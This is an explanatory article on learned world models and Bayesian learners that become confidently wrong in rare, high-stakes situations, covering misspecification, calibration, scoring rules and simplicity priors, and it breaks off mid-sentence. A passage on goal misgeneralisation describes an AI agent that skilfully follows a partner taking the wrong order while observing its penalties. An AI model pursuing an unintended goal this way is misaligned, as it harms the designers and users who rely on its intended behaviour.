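# World models that are usually right but confidently wrong in rare situations

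## World models, confidence and rare situations that decide the outcome

A world model is an agent's representation of what situations occur and what follows from each action. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or a language model that operates other software, and its choices depend in part on the world model's predictions. Some world models predict almost everything correctly but assign near-certainty to false predictions in a few rare situations. These errors usually do little harm. But if those situations account for most of the total gain or loss, a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can still lead to ruinous losses for its user.

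A rare decisive situation is one that seldom occurs but contributes much of the total gain or loss. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) count an infrequent event as a rare event only if removing it from the environment would substantially change the long-run value of the agent's behaviour. Their examples include a link that fails in a computer network, a gust of wind that rolls a robot over and sudden turmoil in a market. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a similar definition, under which the large effect can be good or bad.

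### The loop from observation to action

An agent observes, updates its picture of the situation, predicts the results of its possible actions, acts, and observes again. In the notation of *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the world is in state $s_t$, which the agent may see only in part. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which maps its task and everything it has observed and done so far to a probability for each action. The agent usually does not know $p$, so it uses a world model instead.

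The update has two steps. The agent first runs its old probabilities through the transition model to forecast the present state. After making an observation, it multiplies each state's forecast probability by the probability of that observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. This second step is Bayes' rule, and it produces the posterior, which is the agent's set of probabilities after seeing the data. A learner can update hypotheses about how the world works in the same way, such as competing guesses about how dangerous a road is. Both steps depend on the model. If a state has a forecast probability of one in a million, the observation must be about a million times likelier under that state than under its rivals to bring it to even odds, and a state with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees.

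Then the agent plans. It compares actions by their predicted results and takes the best, so an error in the model becomes an error in behaviour wherever it changes the ranking. (A search through many candidate policies can even favour such errors, a problem that goes by the name of model exploitation: the winning policy looks better in the model and is worse in reality.)

### Where the model sits

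Some agents have a separate world model that they can query directly for the next state and use to simulate sequences of future states. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls such a model explicit. The usual example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which runs a tree search over a learned model of its environment and picks the action with the best predicted long-run consequences.

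Other agents have no separate world model, and their predictions are made inside a trained network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network was not given a model of the game. The researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. When they altered the activity that encoded these plans, the agent's moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence of an implicit world model, though in a simple game that is deterministic and fully visible to the agent.

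How much of the world must an implicit model contain? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent which does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals has the transition probabilities encoded in its policy, up to a bounded error:

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability of a transition, $\hat P$ the estimate one can extract from the policy, $n$ the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and $\delta$ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For common transitions this is tight. For rare ones it is loose, and Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not have learned them at all. With $P$ at one in 1,000, even a flawless agent ($\delta=0$) must handle goals of about 2,000 sub-goals before the bound rules out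 an estimate of zero. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state back to any other, which excludes accidents with no way back. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that randomise and see only part of their environment. So general competence does imply a world model, but it is weak evidence about the model's rare corners.

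Finally, designers may assume a model. A classical controller treats the world as linear with Gaussian noise: $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t$. The engineer may estimate $A$ and $B$ from data, but assumes the linearity and the Gaussian noise. When the state can be observed only through noisy sensors, a Kalman filter computes the posterior, and the controller then acts as if the estimated state were the true one. As Zhu notes, this is optimal in the linear-Gaussian setting with quadratic costs. The confidence comes from the Gaussian assumption, which gives a shock of more than six standard deviations above the mean a probability of about one in a billion, however often such shocks actually occur.

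Papers differ in how they use "explicit" and "implicit". *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) uses "explicit" only for hand-written simulators and classes learned neural models as implicit, which would make MuZero's model implicit.

### The crossing

Suppose a delivery robot gains a reward of 1 each time it crosses a certain bridge, but one crossing in 1,000 ends in an accident that loses it 5,000. The true mean reward per crossing is $1-0.001\times5{,}000=-4$, so the robot should stay at home, which yields 0.

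If the robot's model puts the hazard at one in a million, it predicts a safe crossing every time and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The mean payoff per crossing under this model is $1-0.000001\times5{,}000=+0.995$, so the robot crosses. Over 1,000 crossings, the model predicts a profit of 995, but the average result is a loss of about 4,000.

An evaluator who looks at prediction quality will hardly notice. The standard measure of how far a model is from the truth is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the average log-probability per observation that the model loses compared with the true distribution. For the robot's model it comes to

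$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx0.0059\text{ nats,}$$

a nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. For scale, a model that gives even odds to something certain loses 0.69 nats each time. The whole deficit comes from the accidents, at 6.9 nats apiece. On each safe crossing the false model actually scores slightly better than the truth, because it was surer of the outcome that occurred.

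A comparison with an over-cautious model makes the trouble plainer:

| Hazard in the model | Mean per crossing under the model | Choice | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | +0.995 | cross | 0.0059 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 (true) | −4.0 | stay | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | −49 | stay | 0.0067 nats |

The first model has a better average log score than the last, even though it is wrong by a factor of a thousand and leads to a disastrous decision. The last model is wrong by only a factor of ten and leads to the right decision. The scores come out this way because the log score weights each outcome by how often it occurs and does not include the 5,000 at stake, whereas how well the robot does depends on frequency multiplied by stakes. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, defines the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables, and the cautious model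 is better by that standard.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast can beat the true distribution in expected score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that no proper rule can separate distributions with different tails, the far ends where the extremes lie. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, found that using many rules together does no better. The true distribution may still score best, but a forecast with badly wrong tails can score arbitrarily close to it. These theorems concern the limit of extreme values, in quantities such as rainfall. A bridge with two outcomes is a milder case, because the gap of 0.0059 nats is small but fixed and enough crossings will reveal it. However, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that evaluating rare events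 can take large samples even where a suitable score exists.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on the ice

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast of rain. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration with a tolerance $\alpha$, so that among all cases with the same forecast $v$, the true average probability must lie within $\alpha$ of $v$. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, a model that forecasts one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand still passes, because its forecast is off by only 0.000999.

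Perfect calibration does not fix this either. Suppose ice covers the bridge on one crossing in 1,000, and accidents happen on every icy crossing and no others. A model that gives every crossing a 0.001 probability of an accident is perfectly calibrated, yet on ice it predicts a safe crossing with 99.9 per cent confidence when a crash is certain. If the loss from an accident were 500 instead of 5,000, the model would predict a mean payoff of +0.5, and a robot relying on it would cross in all weather, even though checking the thermometer would have avoided nearly all the losses.

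Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worried about the same trick in lending, where a bank can assign every member of a community the community's average chance of repayment. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the community but wrong about its creditworthy members. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration on every sufficiently large subset that a given class of computations can pick out, so it may not cover rare situations. Allen and colleagues similarly conclude that the usual kinds of calibration do not in general imply calibration in the tail, where extreme outcomes lie.

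### What doubt would change

The robot cannot predict with certainty whether the next crossing will go badly. Part of this uncertainty is chance, which would remain even if the robot had the exact probability of a bad crossing. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, such as whether that probability is one in 1,000 or one in a million. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

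The robot breaks even at a hazard of one in 5,000. If it averages over the two hypotheses, weighted by the probability it gives each, it stays at home once the dangerous one reaches 20 per cent, so it crosses only if it is more than 80 per cent sure of the false one. The harm therefore requires the robot to be confident as well as wrong. A confidently wrong agent assigns high probability to a false prediction with no signal of doubt, so nothing keeps it from acting on that prediction.

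Even if such a signal appeared whenever an input was out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, it could miss rare situations that the data includes. Winter is out-of-distribution for a robot trained only in summer. But an accident that appears three times in a training log of 3,000 crossings is part of the training data, and a model can still get it wrong.

### Three ways to get the hazard wrong

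The rare case may be missing from the data. A log of 1,000 crossings has a 37 per cent chance of containing no accident. If a robot starts out undecided between the two hypotheses and watches other robots make about 1,400 safe crossings in a row, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis to below 20 per cent, and the robot sets off. Even if the crossing is dangerous, such a run has about a one in four chance of occurring. The robot has reasoned correctly from an unlucky sample, and further observation would correct its belief. Frank and colleagues propose learning in a simulator that produces rare events more often than they naturally occur, then correcting for the excess. However, their method assumes that the true probability of the event is known, and the robot's estimate of that probability is wrong.

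Or the model family may be unable to express the case. A family of hypotheses is misspecified if none of its members matches the process that produces the data. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, put this in terms of KL divergence: for at least one action, even the best member of the family stays a positive distance from the truth. One action is enough, and it may be one that the agent seldom takes. A family with a single hazard figure for all weathers is misspecified on the icy bridge. More data will bring the figure ever closer to 0.001 and will never bring in the ice. (A simplicity prior, a starting preference for hypotheses with shorter descriptions, can have much the same effect for a long time in a family that does contain the truth.)

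The designers may also have assumed that the rare case could be left out. For example, they might build a simulator without ice because ice is hard to simulate, or because the robot was meant for a warm country, and then train the robot in it. Zhu calls the general problem the sim-to-real gap, meaning that behaviour learned in a simulator transfers poorly where the simulator differs from the world. Formally this is misspecification too, but it needs a different remedy. An engineer who suspects the model family can try a richer one on the same data, whereas a simulator without ice produces no data on ice for any family to fit, so someone has to question the assumption that ice could be left out.

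### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

An agent with a wrong belief about the world mispredicts the results of its actions, but one with a wrong goal may predict them well and pursue a result its designers do not want. The second problem can arise through goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new setting but the intended goal does not. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully, even though it could observe the penalties it was accumulating.

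This distinction is easier to define than to apply to a given machine. One could also say that this agent falsely believes its partner always knows the way, and Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, without requiring that the agent represent a goal internally. Richens and colleagues explain that inferring a goal requires both the policy and the world model, and inferring a world model requires both the policy and the goal, so behaviour alone cannot settle such cases. In the bridge example, a robot that knows the true hazard of one in 1,000 but counts an accident as a loss of 5, where its owner loses 5,000, also calculates +0.995 per crossing. It therefore crosses exactly as often as the robot with the false model. To tell them apart, one has to find out how many accidents each predicts.

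## Theory of learning: how a false model can grow more certain with data

A Bayesian learner divides a total probability of one among its hypotheses, and new data can only shift probability from some hypotheses to others. This is true even if all the hypotheses are false, so the learner can become almost certain of a false one just because the others predicted the data even worse.

For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, Bayes' rule gives

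$$\ln\frac{P(H_1\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H_2\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\ln\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_2(x_i)}$$

where $p_1(x_i)$ is the probability that $H_1$ gave to the $i$-th observation. The left-hand side is the log odds. Zero means even odds, and 4.6 means 99 per cent for $H_1$. If the observations are independent draws from one source, the average term in the sum approaches $D_2-D_1$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the KL divergences of the two hypotheses from the truth. After many observations the log odds are therefore about $n(D_2-D_1)$, and the odds themselves grow exponentially. Only the difference matters. Both divergences may be large, and the learner will still become certain of the hypothesis with the smaller one.

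*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. If the truth is among the hypotheses, the set contains only the truth. Otherwise it may contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior keeps shifting among them. Modern versions of the result usually use KL divergence. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the truth, among those that the prior does not rule out.

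### Why common situations count for more

For a model that predicts an outcome in each situation $s$, the KL divergence is an average over situations:

$$D=\sum_s P(s)\,D_s$$

where $P(s)$ is how often the situation occurs and $D_s$ is the divergence of the model's prediction from the truth in that situation. Ice on one crossing in 1,000 therefore has a weight of 0.001. This does no harm if some hypothesis is right about both ice and dry road, because its divergence is zero and it wins. The weights matter when the family forces a choice between accuracy in common situations and accuracy in rare ones, as when a statistician fits a straight line to a curve. The posterior then favours the common situations.

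Suppose the delivery robot considers only two hypotheses about its bridge, a hazard of one in a million and a hazard of one in 100, and starts with even odds. The true hazard is still one in 1,000. As the earlier comparison showed, one in a million has the slightly smaller KL divergence, so the posterior will eventually concentrate on it. After the robot observes 10,000 crossings with ten accidents, the expected number, its posterior probability for one in a million is 99.97 per cent. It then crosses the bridge, at an average loss of 4 per crossing.

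A robot that has seen ten accidents can still believe the one-in-a-million hypothesis because the other hypothesis fits the data even worse. Under the one-in-a-million hypothesis, the probability of exactly ten accidents is about 3 in $10^{27}$. The other hypothesis predicts about a hundred accidents, and under it the probability of exactly ten is about 7 in $10^{31}$, roughly 4,000 times smaller. A person looking at the log would reject both hypotheses, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other and cannot reject both.

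The result also depends heavily on luck. Each accident moves the log odds by 9.2 towards the cautious hypothesis, and it takes more than 900 safe crossings to undo that. With twelve accidents instead of ten, the robot would be just as certain that the risk of an accident was one in 100, and it would stay at home.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

If two false hypotheses are equally far from the truth, chance alone decides which one the learner comes to favor. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) worked through the simplest case, in which the data are tosses of a fair coin and the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The learner starts with even odds. Both hypotheses have a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the truth, but the posterior does not stay near one half.

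Each head adds $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.405$ to the log odds of 0.6 against 0.4, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log odds follow a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 tosses this distance is $0.405\times100=40.5$. For the posterior to lie between 1 and 99 per cent, the log odds must be within 4.6 of zero, which requires between 4,995 and 5,005 heads. Yang and Zhu put the probability of this at 8.76 per cent. In the other 91 per cent of runs, one hypothesis has more than 99 per cent of the posterior, and it is 0.6 as often as it is 0.4.

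A fair coin can easily give 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses. The odds in favour of 0.6 over 0.4 are then about $4\times10^{17}$ to one, although anyone who calculated the proportion of heads, 50.5 per cent, would see that 0.6 is wrong. More data makes this false certainty more common, as the share of runs with a posterior between 1 and 99 per cent falls from 27 per cent after 1,000 tosses to 0.9 per cent after a million. Because the log odds follow a random walk that keeps returning to zero, a learner that goes on tossing will eventually swing from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

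Exact ties between false hypotheses are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem over many observations. Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth and will eventually dominate the posterior. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis of 0.6 still had more than 99 per cent of the posterior in 14.8 per cent of datasets. Such errors occurred in more than 1 per cent of datasets at every length from 36 to 11,611 tosses. They arise only when one hypothesis is too high and the other too low. When the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.42, the posterior readily favours 0.42.

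Giving each model a parameter that it can fit to the data does not help either. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, the truth is a normal distribution with variance 1, and two models estimate its mean but assume variances of 4 and 0.39. The models are equally wrong, and the posterior again goes to one extreme or the other. This happens only if the models still differ when each is at its best fit. If one model assumes that a pair of scales reads slightly low and the other that it reads slightly high, but the scales are fair, both will estimate a bias near zero. The posterior then varies at random from dataset to dataset, but Yang and Zhu consider this less serious because the two models make nearly the same predictions.

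### Near-certain evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why the Bayesian methods biologists use to infer evolutionary trees from DNA produce suspiciously high probabilities. The first such calculation gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. Many biologists now print the probability of a branch only if it is below 100 per cent. Yet for the same species, proteins and the DNA that encodes them can yield different trees, each with near-certainty.

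An evolutionary tree makes predictions about DNA only when combined with a model of how DNA mutates. That model is always simplified, so every candidate is misspecified, including the one with the right tree. Yang and Zhu simulated the DNA of four species whose lines all branch from a single point, with some sites mutating faster than others. They then analysed it with a model in which all sites mutate at the same rate, and with only three candidate trees, each pairing the species differently. No pairing is better than another, but with long enough sequences, one tree received nearly all the posterior probability, and which one varied between simulations.

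In a more realistic test, the candidates included the true tree, which had one very short internal branch. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree received a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 16.6 per cent of the datasets, and the true tree received less than 1 per cent in 25 per cent. The true tree is favoured once there are enough sites, but wrong trees were favoured too often over a range wider than 1,000 to 100,000 sites.

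These simulations show that a wrong mutation model can produce false certainty about trees. It is an inference that this also happens in published work, and Yang and Zhu say only that a wrong model may be a major factor. A rival explanation is that neighbouring sites evolve together, so an analysis counts the same evidence several times. Yang and Zhu reply that this should cause more trouble in genes than in non-coding DNA, whereas biologists find the opposite. One could also blame the user for leaving the true tree out of the comparison. Adding that tree, which has a single branching point, does resolve the paradox, just as adding 0.5 would in the coin example. But biologists may find such a tree implausible, and the results then depend heavily on its prior probability. Lartillot (2023), in *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, reports that the field still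 has no consensus on how to select models.

### Learners that never find their best hypothesis

In the examples so far, enough data leads the learner to the least wrong hypothesis if there is a single one. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that this can fail at every large sample size.

Their learner must predict a label, 0 or 1, and has an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules that output a label for each case. One good classifier errs on, say, 20 per cent of cases, and all the others are bad ones that err on 35 per cent. The bad classifiers are always right on 30 per cent of cases. The remaining 70 per cent are hard, and each bad classifier is right on these half the time, independently of the others. So however many hard cases have occurred, some classifier in the infinite list has guessed them all correctly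 by luck.

The prior penalizes this lucky classifier, but not by enough. After $m$ cases, one has to go through roughly $2^{0.7m}$ classifiers to find one with a perfect record. If the prior gives the $k$-th classifier a probability of roughly $1/k$, the lucky one's penalty is $0.7m$ bits. The good classifier's penalty for its errors is $H(0.2)\,m\approx0.72m$ bits, where $H$ is the entropy of a coin with that bias. The lucky classifier wins because its penalty is smaller. On new cases it errs 35 per cent of the time, like all the other bad ones, and another lucky classifier soon replaces it.

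The gap can reach 16 percentage points when the best error rate is 20 per cent. When the best error rate is 1 per cent, the learner's error rate can stay at about 4 per cent. The result holds even if the good classifier starts with a prior probability of 99 per cent. A prior that falls off faster along the list, say as $1/k^2$, narrows the gap, but some gap remains when the best error rate is low enough.

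This is compatible with the convergence theorems because those need further conditions. Grünwald and Langford say it usually suffices for the family to be simple, for example with a fixed number of parameters, or convex, meaning that any weighted average of hypotheses is itself a hypothesis. Their family is neither simple nor convex, and it is misspecified because each hypothesis assumes the same error rate on every case, when some cases are harder than others. The same prior and data are still enough to approach the best error rate under another rule they give, which adds a penalty of $\sqrt{(\ln(1/P(c))+\ln m)/2m}$ to each classifier's observed error rate and picks the classifier with the lowest total.

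An infinite list of random guessers is artificial, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports similar behaviour in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. The evidence comes from simulations, without a proof. In one experiment, the true relation between $x$ and $y$ is a flat line at zero. About half of the data points scatter around the line, and the other half sit exactly at (0, 0). The learner considers polynomials up to degree 50 and assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The flat line is among its hypotheses, has substantial prior probability and is closest to the truth. Yet with 100 data points, the learner fits a wavy curve that predicts poorly. It did very well when Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at (0, 0), so points that lie exactly on the true line had caused the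 poor fit.

In the main experiments, only four of 50 or 100 candidate variables affected the outcome. Over roughly the first 100 observations, the learner's average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, and larger than the learner predicted. It recovered eventually, but needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise really was constant, the extra variables did no harm.

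The learner's log score was fine throughout. Its prediction is an average over many hypotheses, and such an average can have a better log score than any of its members, even if each member predicts badly. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore see no need for a repair if only the log score matters. The trouble appears when someone uses the prediction for its intended task, as with the robot that crossed the bridge relying on a model with a good average score.

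### Giving the data less weight

Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(H\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;P(H)\,\bigl[p_H(x_1)\cdots p_H(x_n)\bigr]^{\eta}$$

At $\eta=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at $\eta=0$ the learner ignores the data. In the coin example, a learning rate of 0.1 shortens each step from 0.405 to 0.041. After 10,000 tosses, a false hypothesis then has more than 99 per cent of the posterior in about 26 per cent of runs, compared with 91 per cent at $\eta=1$. But a fixed learning rate only delays the problem in this example, because the random walk is still unbounded. After a million tosses, the learner is as overconfident as it would be after 10,000 at $\eta=1$.

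The best value of $\eta$ depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. The safe Bayesian method tries a range of values. For each one, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the observations so far, and averages the individual hypotheses' log losses on the next observation, weighted by that posterior. It then chooses the $\eta$ with the lowest total. An ordinary Bayesian would instead compute the loss of the averaged prediction, which can be low even when the individual hypotheses disagree and predict badly. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing $\eta$ by the loss of the averaged prediction gives a value near 1 and fails to solve the problem.

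The safe method needed about twice as much data in the regression with the wrong model as in the one with the correct model, which is about the best one can expect when half of the points carry almost no information. With the correct model, it usually did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian updating. It also takes more computation, since the main experiments required a separate posterior for each of 25 learning rates after every observation. One of the method's four versions was not competitive, and choosing among the other three involves trade-offs, such as between better predictions and better estimates of how accurate those predictions are. The existing proof of convergence assumes a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ, and it applies to the average of all posteriors to date, although a user would normally want the latest one. Grünwald and van Ommen call their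 data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behaves this way.

The method has a further limitation in rare, decisive situations. It gives less weight to all observations, common and rare alike, and is still designed to find the hypothesis with the least KL divergence. In the robot's bridge example, that hypothesis is that the hazard is one in a million. The conditions of the convergence proof hold there, so the safe method would lead the robot to accept this hypothesis and cross.

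### Could the truth be among the hypotheses?

An obvious remedy is to give the learner so many hypotheses that one of them is true. Grünwald and Langford cite a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins showing that if the set of hypotheses is countable and includes the truth, the posterior will converge to the truth with probability one. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it can take very long if the true hypothesis has a tiny prior probability.

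AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, takes this idea to its limit by giving some probability to every computable environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, says that AIXI does reasonably well in all of these environments under some assumptions. But AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it. A real agent is part of its environment, so it is too small to store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. Its hypotheses therefore do not include the truth, and it loses the guarantees that depend on the truth being among them.

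This argument is hard to dispute for complete models of the world, but many agents can do with less. The coin learner only needs the hypothesis 0.5, and the robot only needs the right probability of an accident given what its sensors can detect. For a bridge, a table of hazards by temperature might be nearly enough. A trading program in a market full of equally complicated programs may not be able to store any adequate model. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), a statistician's working note, takes it as obvious that very few models in use are well specified.

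So what matters in practice is whether a richer family helps when it still leaves out the truth. Sometimes it does. Grünwald and van Ommen discuss a coin learner with the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, whose difficulties disappear if it may also consider everything in between. But in their regressions, adding more variables made the learner worse, because its false assumption was about the noise. Making the family convex would restore good convergence in general, but for regression this means allowing noise from any mixture of any number of normal distributions, which they consider impractical. (A more recent theory, infra-Bayesianism, instead allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world.)

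### Neural networks

A neural network is not an exact Bayesian learner. Training adjusts its numerical weights step by step to reduce the average error on the data, and usually ends with one set of weights rather than a posterior over alternatives. The results about the random walk of the log odds and the succession of lucky classifiers concern posteriors, so they do not directly apply. Grünwald and Langford concede that their proof covers classifiers that output 0 or 1, whereas neural networks output a range of values. They argue that Bayesian models built from such networks will typically be misspecified too, which they say "suggests (but does not prove)" that similar failures are possible. That argument still concerns Bayesian inference over networks rather than ordinary training.

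The weighting by frequency carries over at least to the training objective. Engineers train many networks, including language models, to minimise average log loss, and expected log loss ranks models in the same order as KL divergence from the truth. A situation that makes up one case in 1,000 therefore has a weight of one in 1,000 in training. But a large network may have room to fit both the common and the rare situations, in which case the weighting need not hurt. The theorems do not predict whether training will find such a fit. The theorems also assume independent observations from a fixed source. An agent whose actions affect its data breaks that assumption, as when a robot stays at home and so learns nothing more about the bridge.

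## Why learners prefer simple false models, and how these extrapolate

Many Bayesian learners start, for good reasons, with a simplicity prior, which favours shorter hypotheses. But this prior works against rules with rare exceptions. "The bridge is safe" is shorter than "the bridge is safe except on ice", and on most days both rules predict the same thing.

### The price of an exception

One way to measure simplicity is to count the bits, or yes-or-no choices, that it takes to write a hypothesis down in some fixed language. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), a learner picks the hypothesis $H$ with the lowest total

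$$L(H)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[-\log_2 p_H(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis and the sum is the number of bits it takes to record the data with its help. An outcome with a predicted probability of one half costs one bit, and one with a predicted probability of one in a million costs about 20. The hypothesis with the lowest total also has the highest posterior, provided that the prior halves for every extra bit of length.

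Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, averaged this total over the datasets that the true process could produce. Apart from a term that is the same for every hypothesis, the average is

$$L(H)+n\,D(H)$$

where $D(H)$ is the KL divergence of the hypothesis from the truth, in bits per observation. The length counts once, but the divergence counts again with every observation. A long, accurate hypothesis therefore overtakes a short, inaccurate one only when $n$ exceeds the difference in length divided by the difference in divergence.

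Suppose the delivery robot's short hypothesis puts the hazard of a crossing at one in a million. The true hypothesis adds a 20-bit clause that puts it at one in 1,000. The short hypothesis diverges from the true one by 0.0085 bits per crossing, so it takes about 2,350 crossings on average for the clause to make up for its length. Before that, the false hypothesis usually has the lower total description length.

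The evidence arrives unevenly. Each accident favours the truth by almost 10 bits, and each safe crossing favours the false rule by 0.0014 bits. Two accidents give 19.9 bits, just short of the 20 required, so a learner that picks the lowest total always needs a third. On average, the third accident happens after 3,000 crossings, by which time the robot has lost 15,000. (A robot that averages over both hypotheses can stop slightly earlier, after two accidents, if both occur within about 1,340 crossings.)

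The prior already favored the false rule by about a million to one, and 1,000 crossings without an accident multiply those odds by $(0.999999/0.999)^{1000}$, or about 2.7.

Like the log score, this calculation does not account for the stakes, so the clause would still need 2,350 crossings if an accident cost five million. But it would need about 38,000 if the true hazard were one in 10,000, because accidents would be rarer and each one would be weaker evidence against the false rule.

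If accidents happen on every icy crossing and no others, a more precise exception that mentions ice predicts each accident and saves almost 20 bits each time. At the same length, it would need only about 1,000 crossings. But it would be much longer in a language without a word for ice. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data works like adding such a word, because a network that has already learned a complex feature needs fewer new examples to use it.

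Once a learner adopts the short rule, it predicts the same outcome in all weather. A robot that has crossed only on dry days will predict a safe crossing on ice with 99.9999 per cent confidence, because the rule contains no information about the conditions in which it was learned.

### A straight line through a curve

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* distinguishes this kind of error from overfitting. An overfitted model is too complex for the amount of data and follows the noise, so more data reduces the error. Misspecification error arises because the best member of the model family differs between situations, so more data from the same situation does not help. Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to part of a parabola.

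Suppose that $y=x^2$ exactly, and that the data are spread evenly between $x=0$ and $x=1$. The best line by least squares is

$$y=x-\tfrac16$$

and its typical error is $1/\sqrt{180}\approx0.075$. At $x=10$ the line predicts 9.8 but the truth is 100, so the error is about 1,200 times the typical one.

The usual formula for a prediction interval treats the line's errors as random noise. At $x=10$, it gives a 95 per cent interval of 9.3 to 10.3 with 100 data points, and 9.7 to 10.0 with 10,000. The extra data narrow the interval but don't make the forecast more accurate. If the data had come from between 1 and 2, the best line would have been $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, which has the same typical error but predicts 27.8 at $x=10$.

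A more flexible model can represent more uncertainty. Suppose there are only 20 data points between 0 and 1, with random noise of 0.1. A line and a parabola fit them about equally well, with typical errors of about 0.12 and 0.10. At $x=10$, the line's 95 per cent interval is roughly 8 to 12, while a typical interval for the parabola is 40 to 160. The data leave the curvature very uncertain, and this uncertainty affects predictions more the farther they are from the data. The line's interval is narrow because the line assumes that the curvature is zero.

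With enough data, the parabola's interval would also become narrow, and if the true curve were a cubic, the interval would be centered on the wrong values. Some models, such as Gaussian processes in their most common form, avoid this by assuming only that the curve is smooth and that its values at distant points are nearly independent. Far from the data, the interval returns to its original width, and no amount of data between 0 and 1 will narrow it at 10. But the designer has to choose that width, and a designer who expected values of around 1 would choose one far too narrow to include 100.

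A reader of Steinhardt's post objected that a capable learner would consider other curves and quickly stop fitting a line to an obvious parabola. This is right if the bend is visible in the data. But *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, 2010) points out that a very flat parabola can look like a line even in fairly large samples. And if the robot has never crossed on ice, its data contain no bend.

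Steinhardt would call a parameter value good only if it predicts well in many different situations, including hypothetical ones. He admits it is unclear how to train a model this way, because we usually cannot observe what would have happened in hypothetical situations.

### Fewer variables, more confidence

The line's interval was narrow partly because a line has only two parameters to estimate. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) studies when having fewer parameters makes an agent more confident than its rivals. In the paper's model, Bayesian agents bid for an asset whose value depends on how well its owner can predict a quantity $y$. The agents start out equally confident and see the same data, but they disagree about which variables affect $y$. Each bids according to its own expected accuracy, so the most confident agent wins.

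An agent's expected squared error is

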